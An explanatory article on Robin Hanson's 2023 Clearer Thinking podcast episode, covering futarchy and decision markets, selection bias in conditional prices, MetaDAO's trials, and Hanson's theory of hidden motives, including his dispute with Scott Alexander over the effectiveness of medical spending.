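# Robin Hanson on the Clearer Thinking podcast: futarchy, hidden motives and his views on AI

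## The September 2023 episode and the ideas it assumes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes that governments use betting markets to choose policies, a scheme he calls futarchy. On 8 September 2023 he discussed it with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg in episode 174 of Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking, titled *Systems of governance built on prediction markets*. A good part of the conversation is about the proposal. Much of the rest is about why, for most of Hanson's career, people have told him that his ideas sound interesting and then done nothing with them.

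### The two speakers

Hanson came to economics late. He took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago and worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*. An older personal page, *About Me*, lists his artificial intelligence projects from those years, including expert systems (programs that reason from stored rules) and an autonomous agent. As a hobby, he designed alternative institutions for everything from law enforcement to dividing chores, but he felt that without contacts or credentials he "wasn't getting very far". So he returned to school and finished a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology in 1997. He gave Greenberg another reason for the change. He had thought technical inventions were the key to progress until he noticed how often social arrangements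 block them. Big improvements also seemed much easier to find in institutions than in physics or computer science.

Hanson has written two books. The conversation draws heavily on *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Simler and which argues that people often misdescribe their own reasons for what they do. *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, plays no part in the episode.

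Hanson's work on betting markets as a source of forecasts dates from 1988, before either book. By his own account, he was a principal architect of the first market inside a company, at the hypertext firm Xanadu in 1990, and of the first on the web, the Foresight Exchange, in 1994. From 2001 he worked on the Policy Analysis Market, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to forecast geopolitical events. The project ended in 2003 after an outcry in Congress. Servan-Schreiber (2026), who has built prediction markets for 25 years, recalled in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that opponents objected to wagers on national security and even said the market could aid terrorists. Hanson therefore has a concrete case behind him when he talks about people recoiling from his ideas, though he did not mention it to Greenberg.

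Greenberg has a doctorate in applied mathematics from New York University, with a specialty in machine learning. He founded ClearerThinking.org, which offers free tools for making better decisions, and Spark Wave, which conducts psychology research, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Spencer Greenberg*. In *Spencer's takeaways after 200 episodes* (2024), he explained that experts arrive with a speech they have given many times, and that his job is to get them to depart from it. He tries to challenge the claim without challenging the person, and if the second of a guest's ten points was the crux, he goes back to it. That approach suited Hanson, who had complained to The Browser, in *Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson on the secrets of communication*, that most podcasts consist of softball questions and prepared speeches.

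Hanson claimed that futarchy's biggest weakness is that it makes hypocrisy harder. Greenberg thought this was unlikely to be why people rejected the idea, and he kept asking until Hanson made a narrower claim, that people might turn against the system after trying it and disliking the results. Still, the conversation is friendly. Hanson summarizes most of his evidence and names few studies, and Greenberg mostly tests whether the reasoning is consistent.

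### Reading a price as a forecast

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payouts depend on a future event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law this year and nothing if it does not, and it trades at $0.30. A trader who thinks the bill has a 50% chance expects an average payout of $0.50, a profit of 20 cents per contract, so she buys. Her buying pushes the price up, and she has no reason to continue once it reaches $0.50. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% would rather sell at $0.30. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and an observer can read a price of $0.30 as a forecast of about 30%.

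These traders don't need to care about the public good or the bill, as long as they want to make money and dislike losing it. Hanson described the key idea to Greenberg as harnessing greed for "telling us things we want to know". A trader who has a stake in the outcome or a friend to protect still loses money by pushing the price away from the truth, and that money goes to whoever corrects the error.

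The evidence on whether prices should be read this way is much better now than it was in 2023. The basic test is calibration, which means that about 30% of the contracts that traded at 30 cents should have paid out. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Sachar and Gilead (2026) tested this on roughly a million resolved contracts and questions from four forecasting platforms. They found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, with some systematic errors in areas of high consequence, as quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

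That is a weaker result than it sounds. Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a market which gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning every game would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A harder test is to compare the market with a good forecast from another source, as Crosier (2026) did in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*. The American exchange Kalshi lets people bet every day on the next day's high temperature in various cities. Crosier compared the forecast implied by those prices with the best single public forecast, the National Blend of Models. The market was more accurate in six of seven American cities, and its typical error across all seven was about 10% smaller by the end of the first hour of trading. Traders could see the official forecast and start from there, but between its updates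 the official forecast moved toward the market four times as far as the market moved toward it.

Hanson wants to use such markets in politics, where a price can't simply be read as a probability. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket and found that political prices sit too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract at 75 cents corresponded to a real chance of about 89%, while a weather contract at the same price corresponded to about 69%. The political price still points to the likelier outcome, but reading 75 cents as 75% would understate the chance in politics and overstate it for weather.

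These markets all predict what will happen. Futarchy needs markets that compare what would happen under two different choices, and good calibration on elections or temperatures does not show whether those work.

### Signaling and hidden motives

The other ideas that the episode assumes come from economics and psychology, and a university degree illustrates them. A student will probably say that she is at university to learn. But an employer cannot see directly whether she is clever, diligent and willing to put up with dull instructions. Four years of finished assignments are decent evidence of all three, partly because a lazy or disorganized person would find those years much harder to get through. Signaling is acting to show others a quality or loyalty that they cannot observe directly. The student has a hidden motive if the wish to send that signal is a large part of why she enrolled and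 she does not admit it to others, or perhaps to herself.

Signaling does not require a hidden motive. An applicant who wears a suit to an interview is signaling, and everybody knows it. Hanson is interested in cases where people give a respectable reason for their behavior but another reason fits it better. A student who wanted only knowledge could sit in on lectures without enrolling or paying fees, but few people do. This does not prove that learning is a pretence, since a degree can both teach and signal, and the proportions are hard to measure. Hanson made the comparative claim to Greenberg that education is "really more" about showing that one is smart, conscientious and conformist. He and Simler make the same kind of argument about ten areas of life, including medicine and politics.

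The distinction matters in practice for reformers. Suppose someone invents a course that teaches the same material in half the time but gives no convincing proof of diligence. It should sell if students want what they say they want, but if they mostly want the proof, the inventor will get polite interest and few customers, much like the reception Hanson describes for his own inventions.

### The conversation and the question behind it

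Hanson begins with a company whose board has to decide whether to fire its chief executive, and describes a pair of markets in the company's stock that could advise it. He then applies the same idea to project deadlines, hiring and finally national government, where it is called futarchy. Greenberg asks how people might game the system, and Hanson's answers lead them to discuss hypocrisy and then hidden motives in general. Next they discuss people's unease about money in matters they hold sacred, and digress to a restaurant where the staff would pick the night's specials by sticking darts into pictures of the dishes. Hanson then proposes "tax career agents", investors who would buy the right to a person's future income taxes and so have a reason to help that person earn more. People's fear of such agents leads him to his last explanation for resistance, that the public wants new arrangements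 to come from elites and to leave elites in charge. The episode ends with prediction markets inside firms, where managers tend to shut down a market that has shown them to be wrong.

The episode centers on why Hanson finds it so much easier to design improvements than to get anyone to try them. Greenberg opens with a joke about this, and Hanson calls it a central question for social science. He gives part of his answer in the first few minutes. Technical ideas that work get adopted and stop being new, while social ideas mostly don't get adopted, so one person after another rediscovers them. On this account, social ideas are easy to find because they so rarely get adopted.

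Bad ideas go untried as well as good ones, so decades of neglect cannot show which kind an idea is. Hanson more or less grants this. He told Greenberg that he could not work out the right version of his scheme in advance, and that somebody would have to try a dozen or two variations on a small scale and see what went wrong. He regards paying for such trials as the most valuable altruistic cause there is. He had not approached a restaurant about the darts. By his own count he had been making the case for decision markets for about 35 years, and apart from a few laboratory experiments he had persuaded nobody to test them in any substantial way.

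Ordinary prediction markets have meanwhile become popular. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put $2.7 billion into contracts on the 2026 American midterm elections, after $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, according to Radde (2026) in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called 2026 the year in which these markets went from "an obscure hobby to a multi-billion dollar industry". This growth narrows the puzzle, since many people seem willing to bet on politics and many others to look at the prices. Hanson wanted somebody to test a much bigger step, which is letting a price choose a policy.

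### What the episode leaves out

Hanson has also written about the risks of AI, but the episode barely discusses them. The full transcript contains no discussion of a sudden AI takeoff, machines seizing power or AI causing human extinction. Hanson mentions AI research as his former job, and later names "some new approach to AI", along with UFOs and fusion energy, as the sort of subject where people welcome unusual proposals. The phrase "existential risk" occurs once, in a list of large decisions that better information might improve. Greenberg brings up algorithms that predict reoffending, but his point is that many people would rather have a biased judge than a biased algorithm.

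Clearer Thinking lists artificial intelligence among its regular topics. On 22 June 2023, eleven weeks before the Hanson episode, Greenberg devoted *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* to the views of Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy thought the danger was close and expected it to come from successors to AutoGPT, a program that ran the language model GPT-4 in a loop so that it could pursue goals by itself. On 16 October 2025, Greenberg released *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would be "a death sentence". Hanson's arguments about AI come from his essays and other interviews.

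## Futarchy: letting betting markets choose policies

Hanson's slogan for futarchy is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would still define what counts as national welfare, but decision markets would choose the policies. These markets work in pairs, with one estimating an outcome if a policy is adopted and the other estimating the same outcome if it is not.

### Two markets in one company's stock

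Hanson told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that boards put off firing chief executives because the members are often the executive's friends and don't want to cause trouble. He proposes two new markets that trade the company's stock as usual, but with called-off bets, which are trades cancelled under a set condition. In one market, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the stakes if the CEO is still in office at the end of the quarter, so buyers only have to consider what the company would be worth if she leaves. In the other, the exchange cancels every trade if she leaves, so buyers only have to consider what it would be worth if she stays.

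If the stock trades at $52 in the "leave" market and $48 in the "stay" market, traders expect the company to be worth about 8% more without her, and the board can treat the gap as advice.

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007, first drafted in 2000) made the advice binding. The charter of an imaginary company, OldTek, requires the board to dismiss the CEO if, during 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers offer more for stock in the "leave" market than sellers ask in the "stay" market. Junior employees can trade anonymously, so one who knows that the boss is hopeless can profit from that knowledge without risking his job. The CEO has to trade under her own name, so everyone else can discount trades she makes to save her job.

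The paper's next, larger example is a central bank. Each week, traders in three markets would estimate the results of raising interest rates, lowering them or leaving them unchanged, as measured by a published formula based on growth, unemployment and inflation over the following forty quarters. Hanson chose monetary policy because economists mostly agree on its goals but disagree about how to achieve them.

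### From a stock price to national welfare

A country has no stock price. Hanson told Greenberg that the price of citizenship might serve instead if people could buy and sell it. Otherwise, representatives have to define a national welfare measure, a published number that policies should raise. It could start from GDP and add leisure, nature or international respect. The simplest version in the 2007 paper takes the square root of GDP in each period and averages it over the indefinite future, discounting later years by a few percent a year. The square root makes extra output count for less as a country gets richer. Raising GDP by 21, from 100 to 121, moves the root from 10 to 11, but GDP must then rise by another 23, to 144, to move the root to 12.

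Let W be measured welfare, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, N a new policy and Q the status quo. In the market for N, people trade a contract that pays $W if the government adopts N for some fraction of a contract that pays $1 under the same condition. If the government rejects N, both contracts are worthless and nobody wins or loses anything. The fraction therefore estimates E[W|N], the welfare that traders expect if the government adopts N. A matching market estimates E[W|Q]. If the estimate for N is clearly higher, say 0.52 compared with 0.50 for Q, the new policy becomes law.

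Hanson suggested defining "clearly" as a gap of at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. He also added a veto, under which a policy fails if traders expect it to lower welfare as representatives will define it a year from now. This gives some protection against a badly written definition of welfare.

Representatives would argue about how much trees should count for, and would no longer pass or block bills. On the podcast, Hanson proposed auctioning two slots a day for considering bills. Anyone whose bill passed would receive perhaps 5% of its estimated benefit. If a bill had an estimated benefit of $2 billion and a 40% chance of passing, the expected reward would be $40 million, so its sponsor could bid up to that amount for a slot. In the simpler 2007 version, a proposer would pay a $100,000 fee, and the government would pay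 back ten times that amount if the proposal succeeded.

Greenberg wondered whether this would leave lawmaking to the rich. Hanson replied that a rich person whose bill failed would lose the money. He prefers an auction to letting politicians set the agenda, because lobbyists can persuade them to keep a good bill off it. But the reward depends on the gap between two prices on the day the bill passes, not on what the bill later does. Anything that inflates the gap misleads the country about the bill and overpays its sponsor.

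### When the prices give the wrong advice

Greenberg asked what would happen if people expected the CEO to leave only after a disaster. An example is a firm that would be worth 10 more without its CEO, whatever the state of the economy.

| | Chance | Value if she stays | Value if she leaves | What the board does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good times | 90% | 100 | 110 | Keeps her |
| Bad times | 10% | 60 | 70 | Fires her |

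Averaged over good and bad times, the firm is worth 96 with her and 106 without her. But trades in the "leave" market stand only if she goes, and she goes only in bad times, so nobody should pay more than 70 in that market. In the "stay" market people will pay 100. From these prices, the board would conclude that firing her would lose the firm 30, when it would actually gain 10. The traders are not making a mistake, because anyone who paid 106 in the "leave" market would end up with stock worth 70.

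Hanson calls this decision selection bias. The circumstances that lead to a decision also affect the outcome, so the conditional prices don't accurately measure the decision's effect. He has known about this problem from the start. The slides of an early talk, *Conditional Markets*, list it among the potential problems.

Hanson told Greenberg that the bias vanishes at the moment of decision, as long as the prices reflect whatever the board knows. That works in the example if the news about the economy comes out before trading ends. In good times, the prices are then 100 if she stays and 110 if she is fired. In bad times, they are 60 and 70, so a board that follows the prices fires her either way.

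But the board has to follow them. If everyone knows that it never fires anybody in good times, every trade in the "leave" market will be void in good times, and the price there will be meaningless. Traders also have to know everything the board knows. Suppose they are 99% sure that times are good, while the board knows for certain. A trade in the "leave" market still stands only if the board has seen bad times, so it is still worth 70. In this example, the error stays at full size until traders know as much as the board. The error would be smaller if the board sometimes fired people in good times.

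This is why Hanson wants either to let insiders trade or to let the prices alone determine the decision. If the prices determine it and nobody learns anything more before the market closes, a firing reveals nothing about the economy, and the prices can settle at 96 and 106. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that reversed advice is rare. He drew a company's possible values as an oval, with every point inside it equally likely, and only a carefully chosen oval reversed the advice. This is mildly reassuring, but real boards and recessions may not fit that model.

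### Deciding some cases by lot

Randomness can remove the bias. Hanson's older suggestion was to roll two dice before a decision and, if both came up one, to decide by coin flip. The result of the flip doesn't depend on the economy, so contracts that count only if both dice come up one would trade at 96 and 106.

Imposing changes at random is expensive, so the blog post proposes that a futarchy instead randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. In the example, the board would occasionally spare a CEO it had decided to fire. On its own this barely helps, because spared CEOs are a tiny share of those who stay, and the "stay" price falls only from 100 to about 99.8. It works much better with a contract that counts only the spared CEOs, as a commenter on the post in effect pointed out. That contract would trade at 60, compared with 70 for the CEOs who were fired,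 which is the right difference for bad times.

Such contracts rarely pay out, which gives people less reason to trade them carefully. *Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a project for betting on whether scientific findings hold up when studies are repeated, offers a remedy. If each study has a 5% chance of being repeated, the organizers multiply the payoffs by 20 for those that are. Traders then have as much reason to be careful as if every study were going to be repeated.

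Without such an adjustment, prices are cheap to manipulate when bets rarely count. A contractor might stand to gain $1 million if officials choose his firm. The officials usually follow the higher price, but the bets count only one time in a hundred. He can put $1 million into a terrible bet and lose at most $10,000 on average. An honest trader who wants to push the price back has to tie up a comparable sum for an equally small chance of profit.

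### The coin experiment and the bronze bull

The blogger Dynomight, who first raised the objection in 2022, thinks it is a fundamental problem for futarchy. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares conditional prices to correlations in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that vitamin D itself helps only slightly, if at all.

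Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market, which Hanson discusses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, also on Overcoming Bias. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. A day before trading ends, traders learn which way coin B lands. The organizer then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the market in the other coin.

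Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to choose at the start, but traders bid coin B far above it, and they were right to. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organizer flips A, and everyone who bought B gets a refund. A contract on B therefore counts only if B always lands heads, so it is worth nearly a dollar.

In that version, the prices had become accurate by the close. Dynomight then designed one in which they don't. Every day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market ends immediately and an equal chance that the organizer reveals whether coin B always lands heads. Out of 200 runs, about 100 end before the reveal. With B priced higher, the organizer flips it in all of these and gets about 59 heads. In the other 100, the reveal comes first, and the organizer flips B only in the 59 or so where it always lands heads. That makes 118 heads in 159 flips,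 so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents and a contract on A 60. Whenever the market ends early, the organizer therefore flips B, even though it has a 59% chance of heads and A has a 60% chance.

Hanson agreed that the prices are badly biased in both cases. He blames new information that arrives after the price but before the decision, and he advises against allowing that sequence. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a separate market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as a third option.

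This solves the problem for the coins, but governments are harder, partly because of Hanson's own safeguards. He wanted prices averaged over two weeks so that a random blip could not decide a law, but that leaves plenty of time for news to arrive between the early prices and the decision. In his blog post, he now recommends a short window, with extra rewards for information provided just before it opens. A short window leaves less time for news, but also less time for other traders to correct a blip or manipulation.

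Other critics argue that a market can produce the bias even when it makes the decision itself. One of them imagines a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The bull would do slightly more harm than good, but traders come to believe that a country approves such things only when its economy is strong. Contracts conditional on approval then take effect mainly in good years, so people pay more for them, and the higher price gets the bull built. A trader who knows that the bull is a waste can't profit by betting against it, because national welfare is high in the years when bulls are built.

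Markets are most useful when each trader has only a little of the relevant information, and traders may well then learn from a policy's approval what the others know. The story depends on this, because if the price already reflected everything traders knew, they would learn nothing more about the economy from approval. This objection seems more serious than the one about the coins, because neither a clear deadline nor putting the market in charge removes it. So far it rests on theory, and nobody knows how large the effect would be.

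### Insiders, idle money and crooked bills

Greenberg said that letting insiders trade sounds like a scandal. Hanson replied that the usual objection to insider trading is that ordinary investors avoid a stock if they expect to lose to people who know more. But in a decision market, an insider can buy on one side and sell on the other to bet on the CEO without betting on the company's overall value, so people who just want to own the stock have little to fear.

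Whoever takes the other side of the insider's bet still loses. Hanson would address this by having the company subsidize an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and loses a little on average to well-informed traders. The company would in effect be buying information. He would also let a company's founders decide whether to allow insider trading in its ordinary stock.

Greenberg next worried that money would sit idle, since a conditional bet might take three years to settle and half the time the exchange will cancel it. Hanson answered that someone who is already betting on the company can also bet on combinations, such as the company's value if the CEO leaves, without putting up much more money. This doesn't shorten the wait, however. The 2007 paper offers a better solution to that problem: denominate the bets in index fund shares, so the money keeps earning a return.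 *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines the related idea of paying interest on the stakes. It also reviews evidence that accurate prices often depend on a small group of traders who correct everyone else's errors, so driving them away could make prices less accurate.

A sponsor might also attach a private benefit to a good bill. Hanson's example was a reform of the parks plus a tax that goes to the sponsor. He said somebody else would propose the same bill without the tax and collect a reward. That should work for large thefts. But if the tax costs the country $10 million, a 5% reward comes to $500,000, which may not be enough to win one of the two daily slots. A loss of $10 million is also far too small to show up in a price for national welfare. A measure based on total GDP might not register the tax at all, since the tax mostly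 moves money from one person to another.

Hanson concedes in the paper that most single decisions have effects too small to detect. He would have the markets approve general policies, such as a rule for choosing stadiums, and those policies could then use narrower measures like regional welfare.

Greenberg asked which concern about gaming was most legitimate, and Hanson chose corruption of the welfare measure. Representatives who want a certain road can add a term that rises if somebody builds it, and speculators will correctly predict that the road raises "welfare". On the podcast, Hanson relied on public disgust to stop this. The paper also proposes letting courts strike down rigged definitions and having several agencies measure welfare separately, with the median as the official figure. Hanson says that at worst the country is back to ordinary politics. That is fair for a single road,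 but an honest mistake in the formula is more worrying. It would tilt every bill until representatives noticed and fixed it, and speculators would profit from finding policies that exploit it.

Hanson worries less about manipulation by rich traders. Other traders can profit by correcting the prices, if they have enough money and the bets have a decent chance of counting. He cites laboratory experiments, some of them his own, in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate.

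### What people have tried

Greenberg suggested that DAOs, organizations whose members hold crypto tokens and manage shared funds through software, would be a natural place to experiment with futarchy. Hanson replied that people there had talked about it "but not really actually done it". MetaDAO launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, two months after the episode, and began using futarchy.

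The design is close to Hanson's CEO example, with a token in place of the stock. Traders buy and sell the token in one market that assumes a proposal passes and another that assumes it fails. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a 3% threshold for the difference between the two prices, averaged over time. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions across nine organizations by about May 2025. One of those organizations, Sanctum, drew 1,648 participants to its first four decisions. That was a higher number than two much better-known DAOs attracted in all of 2024, though some people may have taken part in the hope of qualifying for free tokens.

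MetaDAO's business has grown since then. It earned $2.51 million in fees in the last quarter of 2025, its first quarter with operating income, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. MetaDAO also began moving part of each new project's trading funds into its decision markets, which makes them easier to trade in.

These decisions involve real money, but the figures measure only activity. To find out whether the organizations chose well, someone would have to compare their choices with what an ordinary vote would have produced. The method also suits only decisions big enough to move the token's price, and Blockworks gives a change of mascot as an example of one that is too small. The markets don't have complete control either, since Blockworks notes elsewhere that any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel a proposal. And the bronze bull problem may matter less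 in crypto than elsewhere. A statue does not make a country richer, but a token is worth largely what people think it is worth, so a gesture of confidence may actually raise its price.

Trials outside crypto are rarer. Hanson has mentioned a company run by Jeffrey Wernick in the 1980s and an agency based in India, according to the notes for his interview on Crazy Wisdom. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that he hoped to look in the laboratory for decision rules that withstand selection bias. Bailey's coin market shows that ordinary traders can spot the bias and bet on it.

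### The public markets of 2026

Ordinary prediction markets are much larger, and some already cover matters that governments must decide on. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, with $3.8 billion in trading. On one of them, traders bet on whether the United States will have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. A health official could use the market's price as a warning, but it doesn't show how many cases a vaccination campaign would prevent.

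With some ingenuity, people can derive conditional estimates from such prices. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) did so in July for Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, by comparing changes in the party's chance of winning with changes in the chance that he would drop out. For example, if news raises his chance of dropping out by 20 points and the party's chance of winning by 2, the implied benefit of replacing him is 10 points, which is roughly what the post estimated.

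The calculation assumes that the news changed the party's prospects only by making Platner more likely to leave. Marginal Revolution acknowledges this and prefers Hanson's method of trading the two conditional contracts directly. Direct trading removes the guesswork about how the prices move together, but selection bias remains, because a candidate may drop out for the same reason that his party is about to lose.

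American law could limit how far any of this goes. Minnesota has made prediction markets a crime. Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson discuss that law and the wider backlash against Kalshi and Polymarket in *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission is writing new federal rules, but its authority over some of these markets is unsettled, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in its *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). Hanson has long expected this kind of fight. In 2007 he wrote that life insurance, maritime insurance and futures trading were all once illegal somewhere as gambling or usury, until each won an exception for a purpose people had come to respect.

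## Why people turn the proposals down: hidden motives, the sacred and status

Gambling law can hold back public betting markets, but it doesn't explain why companies rarely use markets to inform decisions about hiring or deadlines. On Clearer Thinking, Hanson offered several explanations: hypocrisy, the threat to managers, discomfort about money in sacred matters, and a preference for elites. Greenberg accepted parts of this but kept suggesting simpler reasons.

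### Getting what one voted for

Hanson's main example of hypocrisy is prostitution. A mayor wins by promising to clean up the city, and the police carry on much as before. That suits voters who only wanted to appear to oppose prostitution. In a futarchy, politicians who made such a promise would have to write a penalty for prostitution into the welfare measure, and the markets would favor whatever policies reduced it, including harsh ones. The police would arrest people, and some voters would turn against the system without having to explain why.

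When Greenberg pressed him, Hanson conceded that this trouble would start only after a trial. But his complaint is that hardly anyone runs trials, and a dislike that begins after a trial cannot explain that.

His hiring example works better. An academic committee says it wants the best scholar, but its members would rather have someone who gets along with them and helps with their own work. A market in future performance ratings might favor George when the committee wants Sally. The people who would have to approve the trial can see in advance that they would lose by it.

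In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson base their case for hidden motives on facts that don't fit the usual explanations. Hanson gave some of these facts about schooling in *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), Wiblin and Harris's interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The last year of high school or college raises pay three times as much as other years do, though students don't learn more in it. When Hanson worked in Silicon Valley, he sat in on Stanford classes without registering. Nobody minded, and one professor wrote him a letter of recommendation.

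Hanson argued that people hide such motives because many social rules are about motives. Hitting someone is forgivable only if it was an accident, so it helps to have a respectable explanation ready. He compared the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions but doesn't make them. These explanations are usually partly true, just as "the dog ate my homework" works as an excuse only because dogs sometimes eat homework.

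Hanson is less careful about how much signaling explains. In *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, a 2018 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked how much of human behavior is signaling, and Hanson answered "well over 90 percent" in a rich society. When Cowen asked for exceptions, Hanson suggested scratching one's butt. If signaling explains nearly all behavior, it is hard to say what behavior would count as evidence against the theory.

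Hanson thinks the hidden motive in politics is loyalty to one's side. He told Greenberg that people care about politicians' positions even when those have no effect on policy, and that opinions line up on a single left-right scale although they could combine in many ways. Greenberg objected that most people sincerely think their side would govern better, so loyalty and concern for results look much the same from outside. Hanson replied that this confidence shrinks when people have to bet. Libertarians he knew were excited about decision markets until they considered a particular question, such as a tax to limit global warming, and wondered whether speculators would agree with them. But sincere people may also find they have doubts when money is at stake.

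### Does extra medicine improve health?

Medicine offers a better test, because researchers have run large randomized experiments on it. Hanson thinks people buy medical care for one another largely to show that they care. Wiblin and Harris illustrate this with the last illness of Charles II of England in 1685, when the royal physicians prodded him with a red-hot poker and attached pigeon droppings to his feet. Hanson suspects the physicians also needed everyone to see that they had tried everything, whatever they believed about the treatments. If that motive is still strong, people probably buy care well past the point where it does them much good. In 2007 he proposed halving medical spending, which he expected to do little harm to people's health. According to Cato Unbound's *Half Right* (2007), the Harvard economist David Cutler agreed with him that much of the spending adds little value.

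Hanson relies heavily on an experiment that the research institute RAND began in the 1970s. RAND randomly assigned families to insurance plans ranging from free care to a deductible of roughly $1,000, with a lower limit for poor families. People with the large deductible used 25 to 30% fewer services, according to an article by Joseph Newhouse, one of the researchers, in PNHP's *Consumer-Directed Managed Care*. Yet free care made no significant difference to the average participant on eight measures of health and habits. *Does free care improve adults' health*, which gives the main results, describes the estimates as precise enough to rule out all but a minimal effect. Free care did improve the eyesight of people with poor vision, and it lowered diastolic blood pressure by 3 mm Hg among poorer people with high blood pressure.

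Hanson attributes the blood pressure result to chance, because the researchers tested about 30 measures and one was likely to look significant by luck. But in *How Free Care Reduced Hypertension in the Health Insurance Experiment*, Keeler, Brook and colleagues (1985) found a benefit of 3.5 mm Hg among poorer patients with high blood pressure and 1.1 mm Hg among richer ones. Chance would be unlikely to produce a larger benefit among the patients who had the most trouble paying for treatment.

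Oregon ran a similar experiment more or less by accident in 2008, when it held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor Americans. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) compared 6,387 winners with 5,842 people who had not won, about two years after the lottery. Medicaid coverage reduced the share who screened positive for depression by about 9 percentage points and nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills, but the study found no significant improvement in physical health.

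In *Contra Hanson on Medical Effectiveness* (2024), Alexander objected that the Oregon experiment was too small to detect the effect of a drug that worked as it should. Coverage raised the share of people taking diabetes drugs by about 5 percentage points. The drugs lower HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, by about one point in the people who take them, so the average for the whole group should have fallen by only 0.05 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.1 points in either direction.

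Alexander also accused Hanson of believing that medicine doesn't work at all. Hanson denied this in *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness* and quoted a passage from his book that praises vaccines and emergency care. His claim is about extra medicine, such as $7,000 a year of it instead of $5,000. Alexander apologized and called Hanson's position reasonable, though he still disagreed about the insurance studies. He had also pointed out in *Response to Hanson On Health Care* that the marginal unit of care "doesn't come clearly marked", so anyone who wants to halve spending has to decide which treatments to drop. Patients don't seem good at this. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) explains that people in the RAND experiment who had to pay cut back on highly effective and less effective care about equally.

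The two also argued about an experiment in the Indian state of Karnataka, where researchers gave free or cheaper hospital insurance to half of 52,300 people. Hanson emphasized that free insurance led many more people to use insurance, without a clear gain in health. At 18 months, 13.46% of the free-insurance group had used insurance in a year, 74% more than the 7.72% in the comparison group. At three and a half years, the share was four times as high, at 2.56% compared with 0.64%. These large relative increases amount to only a few extra patients per hundred, who would need to benefit enormously to change the average health of everyone in the study.

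In a much larger American experiment, the tax authority wrote in 2017 to 3.9 million households, chosen at random from 4.5 million that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin (2019) found in *Health Insurance and Mortality* that the letters increased coverage and reduced deaths, with one fewer death for every 1,648 people aged 45 to 64 who got a letter. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Hanson found in the paper's appendix that for five other age ranges that probability was between 4.4% and 32%. According to Hanson's *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Alexander was then ready to set the study aside.

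*Saved by Medicaid* (Wyse and Meyer, 2023; National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on those letters. It followed 37.5 million poor adults and compared states that expanded Medicaid at different times or not at all. Expansion raised enrollment by 12 percentage points and reduced deaths in the whole group by 2.5% (95% confidence interval 0.43% to 4.4%). If the entire benefit went to the people who enrolled because of the expansion, their risk of dying fell by about 21% (2.5 divided by 12).

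The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The numbers don't add up in new Medicaid paper* objects that this was not a randomized experiment, and the states that expanded Medicaid may have differed from the rest in other ways. Reason's *Debunking the 100000 Medicaid Deaths Myth* (2025) adds that the confidence interval leaves out errors in the assumptions, such as that nobody moved to another state. Both points are fair, but Wyse and Meyer registered their analysis plan in advance, which addresses Hanson's usual worry that researchers try many analyses and publish the most favorable one. Levy and Buchmueller's review, *The Impact of Health Insurance on Mortality* (2025), also found credible evidence of fewer deaths in several kinds of study.

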